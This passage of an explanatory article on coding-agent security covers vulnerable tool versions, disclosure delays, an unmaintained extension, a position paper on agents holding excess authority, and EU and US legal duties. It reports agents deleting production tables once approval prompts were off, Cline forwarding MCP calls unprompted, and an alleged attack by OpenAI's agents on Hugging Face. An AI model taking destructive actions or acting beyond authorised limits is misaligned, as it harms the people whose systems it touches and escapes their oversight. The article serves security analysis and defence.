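| Roo Code | All, up to the final 3.54.0 | None | Switch to another tool |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | Before 26.8.3 | 26.8.3 | Update |
| Z.ai ZCode | 3.11.2.6792 | Unclear | Avoid unfamiliar repositories |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Before 0.2.121 | 0.2.121, released 17 July | Update |

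The article's introduction says an update is enough for four of the five, but its own entry for ZCode supports only three.

Anthropic released the SDK fix 91 days before the advisory, and Mistral released its fix about a month before. Such a delay can protect people who update routinely, because it gives them time to install the fix before attackers learn the details. But many companies deliberately stay on one version of a library until they have a reason to change, and for those 91 days they had no public notice that the new SDK fixed a security flaw. A brief security notice at release that withheld the details would have served both groups.

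Roo Code's users can't expect a fix, because its developers released the last version on 15 May and archived the repository the next day, five months before the advisory. In August, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published an entry on a different flaw, *CVE-2026-81835* (2026), which quotes the developers as saying "we don't encourage anyone to use it." But the extension still installs and runs, so someone who set up its approval rules in spring may see no sign that they are now unsupported.

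Li's tests of shell-command checkers also found defects in Roo Code, and nobody is likely to repair those either. With no one left to make the software match its documentation or correct the documentation, the remaining option is a warning where people install or open the extension. Before developers stop maintaining an extension, they could ship a final release that displays the warning and turns off automatic approval.

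Cornelißen mentions that two related tools, Cline and Kilo Code, are still under development. Someone who switches to either one also has to check its defaults. In Yao and colleagues' study, for example, Cline forwarded MCP calls without prompting the user.

The vendor also has to tell users which protection failed, in which versions and since when, so that they can look for damage and reconsider what else they allowed because they relied on it. Since trust returns slowly after a failure, the vendor could include a harmless test with the notice. Users could run it before and after the update to check the repair themselves.

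### Excess authority with no software flaw

The advisory process depends on a defect in a product. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, an August position paper, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue that an agent can have dangerous power even when every component works as documented.

They describe three developers who had turned off their AI agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed their work. The developers' computers also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. The developers had just created these temporary tables and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and nobody lost data. But no safeguard distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. Someone reviewing the two commands would find nothing wrong, yet the agents would still be able to delete production tables during their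 next task.

The paper calls this an *agentic posture vulnerability*. It has four conditions:

1. The combination of settings and access lasts beyond one event.
2. It applies to work people routinely expect the agent to do.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond what the user authorised, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to investigate.

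The central quantity is *effective authority*, which is everything the agent can cause given its tools, credentials, network access and enforced limits. A forgotten Python rule can meet all four conditions if the machine has production credentials and the team requires approval for production changes. The vendor has nothing to fix in that case, because the rule works as documented.

Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams keep an open record for such a combination. It would list the affected agents and credentials, the authority they have, evidence of what users authorised, an owner, and a remedy or a dated decision to accept the risk. For the database case, the remedy would be read-only access by default, with temporary permission and a separate approval for structural changes. The team would close the record only after retesting every affected configuration. An alert for the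 exact command that deleted the tables wouldn't be enough, because the agent could cause similar damage with another command.

Security teams have long managed excessive permissions and bad configurations, and the paper acknowledges that it identifies no new root cause. It proposes a way to track the problem. Its authors work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents, and the database case is anonymous and can't be checked. The paper lists four predictions to test, including that such records would lead to more verified fixes than handling alerts one at a time, but it reports no results yet.

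The definition also leaves much to judgement, because whether a check was "required" depends on a policy that many small teams have never written down. Still, the proposal addresses a problem that vendors' corrections can't solve. Even accurate documentation for the database and the agent wouldn't have shown what those developers' agents could do with both.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties similar to those described here, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions covering the system's limitations, its tested accuracy and cybersecurity, foreseeable circumstances that could affect them, and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires a design that lets supervisors understand the system's limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar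 procedure. A stop button that leaves a payment running would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for a safe state.

High-risk systems include AI used for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent sold for ranking job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a general coding agent usually would not. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

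US consumer-protection law is less specific but covers far more products. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Accurate details further down a page may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable reader might see only the headline.

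In 2020 the FTC applied this law to Zoom, alleging that the company had advertised end-to-end encryption for meetings while keeping keys that could let it access their content. Zoom settled, and the settlement order prohibits it from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises that its agent can't read secrets when the agent can.

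California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, concerns whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The state alleges that a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was foreseeable because those safeguards were weak. It still has to prove this in court.
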